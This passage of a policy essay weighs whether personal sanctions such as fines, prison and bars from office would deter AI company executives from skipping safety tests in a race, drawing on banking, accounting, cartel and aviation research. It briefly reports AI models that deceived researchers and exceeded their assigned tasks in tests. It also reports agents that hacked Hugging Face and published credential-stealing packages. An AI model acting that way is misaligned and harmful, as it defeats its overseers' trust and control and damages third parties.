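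Personal liability could make managers too cautious. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues examined whether about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census had invested in steam power, an expensive new technology. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after a law was passed.

Marriage dates aren't random. A banker who married later was probably younger, or on a second marriage, and might have run a bank differently anyway. The setting is also unusual. In a brief on the research, Koudijs and colleagues note that there was no deposit insurance at the time and that none of these banks was too big to fail. Depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to watch the managers.

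The more important difference for AI is that these bankers owed money because the bank had failed, not as a penalty for misconduct, so no regulator had to prove what they knew or who had approved a loan. The closest equivalent would be a law making a developer's founders pay part of any damages that the company couldn't cover. The study is much less informative about a fine that a regulator imposes one time in ten, after a long investigation, and that a company or insurer may then pay.

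### Executives who have to sign the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts risks 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. A similar requirement could apply to the safety report that accompanies a new AI model.

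A month before the Act, the SEC had ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, most of them by 14 August 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not an executive signed on time. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found small price rises at banks, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to judge. Both studies measured whether investors learned anything from the signatures, so they don't show whether executives changed their behaviour. An executive could have become much more careful without any change in the share price, or could have signed without checking the accounts.

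Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied behaviour more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. They used the accounts of US listed companies from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much managers manipulated profits. Manipulation through accounting choices increased until 2002 and then fell. But companies then did more real earnings management, such as cutting research or offering discounts late in the year to reach a profit target. This can harm a company more than accounting manipulation does, but an executive can honestly certify the results.

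The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required checks of internal controls, and the scandals themselves had frightened managers and investors. The study therefore can't show that the signature or the threat of prison caused the change.

A similar substitution could still happen at AI companies. Suppose a chief executive must certify that the company has run a list of required tests. The executive will probably make sure staff run them, but might save the three weeks by shortening work that isn't on the list.

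### What managers say deters them

The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to find out what stops companies from forming cartels. For *The Deterrent Effect of Competition Enforcement by the OFT* (2007), Deloitte surveyed about 200 companies, as well as competition lawyers. The companies ranked the sanctions in this order:

1. Criminal penalties
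2. Disqualification of directors
3. Adverse publicity
4. Fines
5. Private claims for damages

The two highest-ranked sanctions are personal. Corporate fines rank fourth, even though they can reach 10% of a company's turnover. This is the most direct support for the view that executives care more about themselves than about the company's money.

However, no British court had convicted anyone of the criminal cartel offence when the companies answered. The first convictions came in 2008, and there have been very few since. Respondents were therefore ranking the sanctions by severity, probably with American prison sentences in mind, rather than by likelihood. Managers who agree to a survey on competition law may also differ from those who fix prices.

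Such surveys also give inconsistent estimates. In 2007 the lawyers' answers implied that each cartel investigation deterred about five other cartels, while the companies' answers implied 16. A second study for the same authority, *The Impact of Competition Interventions on Compliance and Deterrence* (2011), surveyed some 800 businesses and put the figure at 28. It would be unwise to rely on any of these figures, but they all suggest that managers notice when the authority investigates someone else.

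Evidence on risk-taking under the UK's Senior Managers Regime also comes mainly from interviews and surveys. The regime applied to every British bank from the same day in March 2016, so there were no similar banks outside it for comparison. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found them more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Interviewees in research described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) said that managers took decisions more conscientiously and documented them better, but some complained of a "cover your back" mentality. The regulator's own evaluation was equally positive and relied on similar methods.

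Australia introduced a comparable system for banks in 2018. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* draws on a survey and 41 interviews with executives and people who report to them at 15 organisations. The study found that executives felt more accountable and managed risks more actively. The usual objections were less serious than expected. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports little evidence of excessive fear or trouble recruiting, though paperwork increased and some banks benefited much more than others.

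The Australian rules threatened executives with disqualification and loss of deferred pay, but not with personal fines or prison. If the interviewees were right about their own behaviour, much of the change came from knowing who was responsible. But none of these surveys measured whether the banks made fewer bad loans.

### Fired managers and pooled studies

Managers can also suffer personally without being sanctioned by the state. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin traced all 2,206 people whom US authorities had identified as responsible for misstated accounts in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of them had been fired. About 28% faced criminal charges, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

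Companies removed the people responsible for fraud, which counts against the claim that only shareholders bear the consequences of corporate wrongdoing. Removal was more likely when the fraud had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. A frontier developer whose founder controls the votes fits this pattern poorly.

The 93% also applies only to people the authorities had caught and named. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If all of those led to cases that named the right people, a manager starting a fraud would have about a 31% chance of losing their job over it. The real chance must be lower, and the figure doesn't measure whether fear of dismissal stopped anyone from committing fraud.

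*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper, 2016), a systematic review, pooled several dozen studies of corporate crime to compare new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Laws and punishments had little or no consistent effect on their own. Combinations worked best, and reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

The pooled result does not show that punishment fails, because the studies differ so much. They cover pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud, and many compare companies that regulators punished with companies they didn't. Regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, who may keep offending at a high rate even if the punishment helped. Personal sanctions are also so rare that few of the studies could test them separately.

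### Whether personal sanctions add to corporate ones

A proper test of whether personal penalties change company behaviour would keep the company's penalty the same and change only what its managers could lose. New England's marriage laws came close to this, because they changed what a bank's president could lose without changing what the other shareholders could lose. Personal liability can therefore add to the effect of a company's own losses.

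None of the modern reforms allows the same comparison, because South Korea introduced prison terms and company fines in one law, and Sarbanes-Oxley came with many other rules. The review's finding on combinations is consistent with using both personal and company sanctions, though the combinations it covered were mostly of inspections, penalties and advice to companies. The cartel survey suggests that managers would fear a personal sanction more than a fine on their employer.

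Personal sanctions therefore probably add some deterrence when managers expect to suffer them. The New England bankers could lose a large part of their families' wealth, but no study included enough billionaire founders to show how much deterrence personal sanctions add for them.

### Whether likelihood matters more than harshness

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much stronger evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. For example, adding police in high-crime areas reduces crime, while lengthening already long prison terms has little effect. The experienced judges in Becker's essay believed the same thing, and Nagin's review supports their belief with better evidence than anecdote.

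One plausible reason is that offenders often don't know the maximum sentence. Another is that the twentieth year in prison is far away and probably adds less fear than the first. Nagin specifies that the evidence for deterrence concerns the chance of being caught, not the chance that a court will then imprison the offender.

Most of this research is about burglary, drugs and violence, and many of the offenders are young men who act on impulse. Harsher penalties might deter executives more, because they have more time to calculate and more to lose. But *The government's bank reforms wouldn't have saved us a royal commission*, in The Conversation, mentions research suggesting that white-collar offenders also often pay limited attention to possible penalties. Sarbanes-Oxley's maximum sentence of 20 years probably didn't look very threatening after 2005, when a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy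 of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act.

Research on workplace safety provides better evidence about companies. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and their cost fell by 26%, without any executive having to go to prison.

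Inspectors seem to need some power to punish. Emile Tompa of Canada's Institute for Work and Health found that penalties reduce injuries and deaths, while inspections without penalties have a weaker effect, according to The Safety Mag's *Ontario’s $500,000 safety fine will reduce workplace injuries and fatalities, says expert*. South Korea's experience also supports this, since deaths fell most in the year inspections became tougher, not the year chief executives first faced prison.

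Legislators who want to deter safety shortcuts at AI companies should therefore probably focus on detection first. Raising a maximum sentence from five years to twenty is easy and sounds tough, but the evidence is weakest for this kind of change. Introducing a small but likely personal sanction where none exists could matter much more.

### Whether the findings apply to rare disasters

Falls, injuries and false accounts happen often enough for researchers to count them, but AI models might cause a catastrophe only once, or never. The people who skipped the test before a catastrophe might also have skipped it twenty times before without causing harm.

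South Korea's 2026 figures show that frequent accidents and rare disasters can follow different trends. Deaths from falls, the most common type of fatal accident, dropped by 38% to 124. Deaths in manufacturing rose from 119 to 132, but would have fallen by one without a factory fire in March that killed 14 people. If a single accident can reverse the trend in an industry with more than a hundred deaths, researchers cannot use accident statistics to measure whether a law prevents AI disasters.

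Pressure to reduce common accidents may also do nothing about rare ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But preventing slips and back injuries takes different precautions from preventing explosions. An AI developer could similarly reduce the number of rude or false answers from its chatbot without learning whether the model can break out of a test environment.

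The New England study is more encouraging, because the extra losses came in a severe depression, years after some of the risky decisions. Bankers with more at stake had prepared better for a rare event. But they could learn from the recent panic of 1857 and knew roughly what a bank run would cost them, while the head of an AI company has no such experience to go on.

A penalty that applies only after a disaster also can't be likely. Suppose a skipped test leads to a catastrophe once in 1,000 releases. A 20-year sentence that applies only after a catastrophe then averages about seven days in prison per skipped test, even if conviction is certain. If auditors caught half of all skipped tests and each led to one month in prison, the average would be about 15 days, and executives would see it happen to people they know. The regulator could also count how many tests companies skipped each year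 to see whether the penalty was working. It still wouldn't know how many catastrophes the tests prevented, which depends on whether they are the right tests.

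## Executives who believe racing ahead is justified

The chief executive in the skipped-test case may have a better motive than money. They may believe that a careless rival will release a similar model regardless, and that the world is safer if a careful company releases one first. To them, three more weeks of testing would give the rival an advantage. An executive who sincerely believes this may accept a penalty that would deter one who only wanted a bonus.

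Sam Altman made the first part of this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, months before they and others founded OpenAI. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

### When a shortcut could make the world safer

Even if the executive is right about the rival, the shortcut can do more harm than good. In a hypothetical example, two developers start with an equal chance of being first, and only the first one's model can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 3% if the careful developer builds it and 5% if the rival does. Skipping a test adds 0.1 percentage points to a developer's risk.

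| What happens | Careful developer's chance of being first | Risk from its model | Risk from the rival's model | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody skips the test | 50% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.00% |
| The careful developer skips it and gains a little | 52% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 4.01% |
| The careful developer skips it and gains more | 55% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.96% |
| Both skip it | 50% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.10% |

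The shortcut lowers the overall risk only if it raises the careful developer's chance of being first by more than about 2.6 percentage points. If the rival responds by skipping its own test, neither company gains a lead and both models are more dangerous. Executives in a race are also badly placed to estimate these numbers, because they want to win and are mostly guessing how careless the rival is.

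Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a similar race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, danger rose with the number of teams and with how much each team minded losing. Knowing more about one another's progress could also increase the danger, since teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners.

### What four chief executives have said

In public, the heads of leading AI developers defend staying near the front of the field, but they rarely, if ever, defend skipping a particular safety test.

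Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries most about authoritarian governments. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building AI could leave it in their hands, but that building it too fast is "reckless". He asked companies to improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that a full pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also wrote that by "Race to the Top" he means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he conceded that the example works better when the leading company sets it, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

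Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, although he had suggested a licensing agency two years earlier. By September 2026 he was publicly agreeing with Amodei. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that he promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have.

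Musk is a clear case of an executive who builds AI despite thinking it extremely dangerous. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he considers artificial general intelligence a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, and he replied to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right". In June 2025 Musk said that AI would happen with or without him, so he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A month later, presenting a new xAI model, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

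Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that he doesn't understand why anyone who believes AI will destroy most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. He expects a good outcome as long as many people have powerful AI, so he doesn't need to argue that a careful company must beat a careless one. Still, he told a podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of being too slow was greater.

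Zuckerberg also rejects Amodei's call for companies to slow down together. AI developers already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, he argued in a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). If he is right, penalties on companies already work. But in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about how its platforms could harm children and teenagers, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). With a stake of about 13%, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.3 billion of that. If the allegations were true, the prospect of enormous liability did not prevent the conduct.

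*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says liability should stay but cannot ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, agrees with him on this.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The race argument also appears in the companies' safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for dangerous capabilities to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment, and to make one only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

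In February, Anthropic (2026) revised its policy, which had committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. It adds that this had not yet happened. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

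*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about such limits is better than retaining a promise the company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

California's SB 53 lets a developer weaken its safety framework openly, so penalties have little effect on that decision. An executive who believes racing ahead is justified may therefore never need to break the law.

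### Delays that no law required

All the same, developers have sometimes given up time in the race without a court or regulator forcing them to.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI ran the tests and acted on the results, unlike the chief executive in the skipped-test case.

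Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, is another example. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Zuckerberg says Meta held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*).

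These decisions are evidence against the idea that AI executives will always put speed first. They are weaker evidence that the executives would accept a real loss for safety. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold its model. Nolan reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose after the announcement, so its delay may have cost its owners little.

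### A simple model of the decision

An executive who weighs the consequences takes the shortcut if

g + v > sum of (p × s) over all the sanctions

Here g is the executive's personal gain, and v is the value they place on staying ahead, measured by what they would pay for it. For each sanction, p is the chance of suffering it and s is its cost to them in money. Putting a monetary value on prison and on beliefs about the future of humanity is artificial, but it shows how the two sides compare.

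Suppose the shortcut is worth $30 million to a chief executive who owns 1% of the company. All these figures are invented:

| Sanction | Cost to the executive (s) | Chance (p) | Expected cost (p × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% share of a $2 billion corporate fine | $20 million | 20% | $4 million |
| Personal fine | $5 million | 5% | $0.25 million |
| Bar from office | $200 million | 5% | $10 million |
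| Prison | $1 billion | 3% | $30 million |
| All four | | | $44.25 million |

If v is zero, the corporate fine, the personal fine and the bar would each fail on its own to deter the executive, because each has an expected cost below the $30 million gain from the shortcut. Prison alone would exactly cancel the gain, leaving the executive indifferent. Together, the four penalties have an expected cost $14.25 million above the gain, so the executive would run the test.

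The total is slightly too high, because a bar adds little to the punishment of someone already in prison. Even if every prison sentence came with a bar that added nothing, the total would be $38.25 million, which still outweighs the gain. The chance of prison affects the result more. The other three sanctions add up to only $14.25 million, and if the chance of prison is below about 1.6%, all four together no longer outweigh the gain. The real chance may be lower than that, since South Korean courts suspended nearly all the sentences in recent cases over fatal accidents.

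Now suppose the executive would pay $100 million to stay ahead. The left side of the formula rises to $130 million, almost three times the expected cost of all the sanctions, so the executive skips the test.

A legislature could respond by raising the corporate fine, but the fine would have to reach about $45 billion if nothing else changed. Tripling the chance of every sanction would also work, though only barely, by raising the total to $132.75 million. This is another reason to prefer better detection to harsher penalties.

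The executive's v can also be negative, if they fear the untested model more than they fear the rival. With no sanctions, they run the test only if v is below minus $30 million. With all four sanctions, they run it unless v is above $14.25 million, so the sanctions change the decision only for executives whose v lies between those two figures.

Nobody knows where real executives fall. Zuckerberg's remark about wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars suggests that being early is worth far more than $100 million to him. But building too many data centres is legal, and someone willing to risk losing money that way may still be unwilling to break the law.

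### Research on moral conviction and punishment

Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson tested how morality and punishment interact in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996). They gave business students scenarios, with varying details, in which a manager could fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or break pollution rules, and asked how likely the students would be to do so themselves. Among students who considered the act seriously wrong, the threat of punishment made almost no difference, because they didn't intend to do it anyway. Among those with weaker objections, legal penalties and the disapproval of others both reduced the intention to offend.

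The first group resembles executives with a very negative v. Paternoster and Simpson did not study people who thought that breaking the law was right. If believing an act is wrong can make punishment irrelevant, believing it is right plausibly can too, but that is an inference from the study. Students' answers about imaginary companies are also a weak guide to what a founder does with a real one.

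For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting, and interviewed some of them again a year later. People reported breaking the law less if they thought the authorities were legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed, or if they thought the offences were wrong. Both beliefs mattered more than the perceived risk of getting caught. Tyler and Steven Blader later found a similar pattern in surveys of employees, who followed company rules more when they thought the rules were legitimate and matched their own values.

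These findings suggest that a committed executive is more likely to run a required test if they respect the rule and the people who enforce it. Amodei, for instance, has publicly asked for laws that require testing and auditing, so he would find it hard to dismiss such a law as illegitimate.

But strong convictions can reduce respect for an authority. In a national survey reported in *Limits on Legitimacy* (Skitka, Bauman and Lytle, 2009), people whose views on physician-assisted suicide were moral convictions trusted the US Supreme Court less to decide the issue. An executive might similarly respect regulators in general but doubt their right to slow down a race that the executive believes will decide humanity's future.

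The evidence on legitimacy also has a basic weakness. Nagin and Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that researchers had shown that fair treatment and obedience are correlated, but not that one causes the other. People who are inclined to obey the law may simply think better of the authorities.

### Conviction or ambition

An executive can claim to fear careless rivals while really wanting money, fame or the satisfaction of winning. Most executives' public positions on racing suit their own companies. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve developers' relative positions, which helps a leading developer such as Anthropic. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Meta was behind in September, and Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, described Zuckerberg's opposition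 to a slowdown as an attempt to keep the company from being held back while it caught up. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported that Meta had caught up.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company. He objects that it is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, which encourages competitors to join the race as well as follow the example. He also considers the example "woefully inadequate."

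None of this proves that the executives are insincere. A person can believe an argument partly because it is convenient, without realizing it. In the model, a founder who would pay $100 million to protect humanity behaves the same as one who would pay that much to beat Google.

Executives who race because they fear a careless rival should be willing to lose to a careful one, unlike executives who want to win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The company has continued to compete with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety. OpenAI could answer that nobody is close enough yet, or that it doubts Anthropic is careful enough. The promise is hard to test because OpenAI makes both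 judgements itself.

### What still works on a committed executive

If an executive values staying ahead too much for a penalty to deter them, a bar can still remove their power to skip another test. This works whatever the executive believes, as long as the bar covers real influence as well as the job title. The bar also has to come soon enough. An executive who expects the race to end in two years has little reason to fear an order that takes five, and may think a trial a decade away will never matter. A court could suspend the executive's authority over releases while the case continued, but it would need good evidence to do so, since the executive might be innocent.

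A second approach is to sanction colleagues whose cooperation the chief executive needs. Suppose a manager has to confirm in the release software that the test took place. The manager gets a $200,000 bonus if the model comes out on time, and doesn't much care which company is first. A 5% chance of the $5 million personal fine has an expected cost of $250,000, so the manager refuses to confirm falsely. The same fine made almost no difference to the chief executive. This approach only works if the law stops the company from paying the fine or offering a bigger bonus.

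Requiring several people to approve a release makes a shortcut even harder. If five employees must each approve it, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all five approve is only 17%. This assumes that they decide independently, which is unlikely in a company whose staff admire the founder. More than 700 OpenAI employees, for example, threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman. Colleagues who share the founder's conviction are no easier to deter than the founder, so a law should probably require at least one approval from an outsider.

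The third approach is a rule that binds rivals equally, which makes it less important to stay ahead of them. Suppose the executive's v is $100 million, with $70 million coming from fear of careless American competitors and $30 million from fear of Chinese ones. If every American developer has to run the same test, and the executive believes they all run it, v drops to $30 million. The gain plus v is then $60 million, which still exceeds the $44.25 million expected cost of the sanctions. But if inspectors also double the chance of every sanction, the expected cost rises to $88.5 million and the executive runs the test.

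Amodei proposes inspectors of this kind, embedded evaluators who would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They would make violations easier to detect and reassure each company that the others were complying. Without that reassurance, an executive may suspect that rivals are secretly skipping the test and conclude that it would be foolish not to do the same.

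A voluntary agreement is unlikely to achieve this. Forlini points out that coordination fails if one party doesn't comply, and Zuckerberg has said the industry doesn't need coordination. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A statute avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on agreement between companies.

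The Sanders bill would bind every American developer in this way and direct the government to seek similar policies abroad. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* describes it as unlikely to pass under the current administration. A law that required only a specified test would burden companies less, so it might have a better chance of passing.

Equal rules help less with an executive who only wants to win. If every competitor runs the three-week test, one company that secretly skips it gains three weeks on all of them. The rule therefore makes cheating more attractive to that executive, and only detection and punishment can offset this.

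Amodei's estimates make competition with China a poor excuse for skipping a required three-week test, although executives could still argue that the test helps Chinese developers, whom an American law would not bind. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months, and three weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. Three weeks matters much more against American rivals, which are often only a few months apart, and the law can bind those companies.

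## How personal liability affects reporting, hiring and location

A manager who could be fined for falsely confirming a safety test has a good reason to refuse to confirm it. But if the same manager later realises that they set up the test wrongly, the threat of a fine is a reason to say nothing. Personal liability can also fall on people who had no power to prevent a shortcut, and it can deter careful people from taking the jobs where they would be most useful.

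### Why people stop reporting

In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines plane taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Three air traffic controllers were prosecuted, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then reported 50% fewer incidents, according to the journalist Moxon. In a document on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the Dutch air traffic service says reports "tumbled" after the convictions. The controllers received no penalty, so a lower maximum fine would not have prevented the drop in reporting.

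Aviation incident reporting fell in Denmark without anybody being prosecuted. In 1997 the country's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of incident reports under a freedom of information law. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, but confidential and free of punishment. According to a Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the new reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and the regulator acted on them.

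Reports probably fell because reporting became riskier, since flying is unlikely to have become so much safer at the same time.

The United States has had a protected reporting programme since 1975. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that pilots, mechanics and others send their reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, sees them. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if:

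- they broke the rule by accident;
- the violation involved no crime or accident, and did not show that they were unfit for the job;
- the FAA had not found them in violation in the previous five years;
- they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Suppose an AI researcher accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet. The fine is $50,000, and there is a 5% chance that a regulator finds out if the researcher stays silent. Staying silent has an expected cost of $2,500, while reporting the mistake costs the full $50,000. With protection like aviation's, the researcher could report it without paying the fine.

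The chief executive who skipped the test would not get this protection, because they did so deliberately. The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the hacking tests could continue might have qualified if their advice had broken a rule, but no such rule existed. Their 10 days to report would have run out on 7 July, the day the company restarted the tests and four days before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. NASA passes on urgent warnings quickly, so an equivalent system for AI might have alerted other people in time.

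Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written a given report about a near miss. A report about hundreds of AI agents hacking would point to one of a few companies, and perhaps to one team. A promise not to punish honest mistakes would therefore matter more than removing names.

### What AI companies and their staff can report

AI developers must report some incidents, but the rules leave out many near misses. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face attack but not about a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials.

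OpenAI may not have had to report either incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which probably means physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The reporting duty also may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

In California, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but they choose which assessments to carry out. As LawAI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. It recommends that California require developers to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't benefit from failing to look for them.

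One proposal for Europe is that companies that report could receive protection from sanctions, as in aviation. This protection should probably exclude deliberate violations. Otherwise, a developer could skip a test, release the model, and file a report to avoid the fine.

Staff can also go to the authorities themselves. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, provided their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The head of safety in the skipped-test case would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer in another department might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report illegal conduct, and may not help those who report conduct that is dangerous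 but legal. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws protect people from their employer, but not necessarily from the state. If the manager who quietly dropped the test wanted to tell the attorney general, the company could not legally fire the manager for reporting it, but a new personal liability law could still let the state fine the manager for dropping the test. Legislators could reduce the penalty for people who come forward before anyone is hurt, with a smaller reduction for whoever gave the order.

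### Blaming people who can't stop a release

A head of safety is an obvious person to blame for a safety failure, even if the chief executive ignored their advice. American authorities have already pursued two security chiefs in similar positions, Joe Sullivan of Uber and Tim Brown of SolarWinds.

In a survey of 400 IT decision makers in the United States and Britain by the security company BlackFog, 70% said that stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job, according to BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability*. About a third called the trend a "no-win" situation for security chiefs, who suffer inside the company if they report failings and face prosecution if they don't.

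TechRadar's *Security leaders don't want to be held personally liable for attacks* reports that 41% of survey respondents thought the risk of personal liability had made their boards take security more seriously, but only 10% had received more money for it. The survey came from BlackFog, which sells security products and so benefits if security chiefs are worried and want bigger budgets. But the gap is plausible if the person at risk doesn't control the budget.

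Fortune (2025) reported that 38% of respondents to a survey by the security company Fastly had changed their disclosure policies and added insurance to protect security staff, but neither change makes a system harder to hack. In a 2024 survey by Proofpoint, another security company, 67% of British security chiefs said they wouldn't join an organisation that didn't insure them against personal liability, according to Raconteur. The proportion who worried about liability had fallen to 61%, from 79% a year earlier, so the fear may fade if few cases follow.

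After the SEC charged Brown, the law firm Debevoise argued in *Resisting Hindsight Bias* (2023) for a more lenient standard, under which regulators would ask whether a security chief made a good-faith effort to do the job. This standard would protect a head of safety who tried and failed, but it would not address a chief executive who overruled them.

A better rule for AI would make people liable only for decisions they had the authority to make or stop. If the head of safety can block a release but approves it without the required test, the head of safety would be liable. If the chief executive overrules the head of safety, liability should move to the chief executive. The law could require the chief executive to do this in writing, so that the company can't later claim the head of safety agreed.

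This rule encourages heads of safety to object to every release, because a warning always protects them. A chief executive who receives a warning before every release soon stops reading the warnings. Empty warnings would be harder to write if each objection had to cite a specific missing test or unexplained result.

### Who still wants the job

India provides the best evidence that personal liability makes people leave their posts. A 2013 law made independent directors, who sit on a company's board without managing it, personally liable for corporate wrongdoing that they knowingly allowed or that happened because they weren't diligent. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, found that the share of independent directors leaving each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9%. Departures of inside directors, whom the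 change didn't affect, did not rise significantly.

Directors with relevant expertise were more likely to leave, but so were those with poor attendance. The directors who stayed came to more meetings. The study estimates that the replacements lowered the companies' value by 1.16%. This is a loss to shareholders, but it doesn't show whether the companies became more or less careful.

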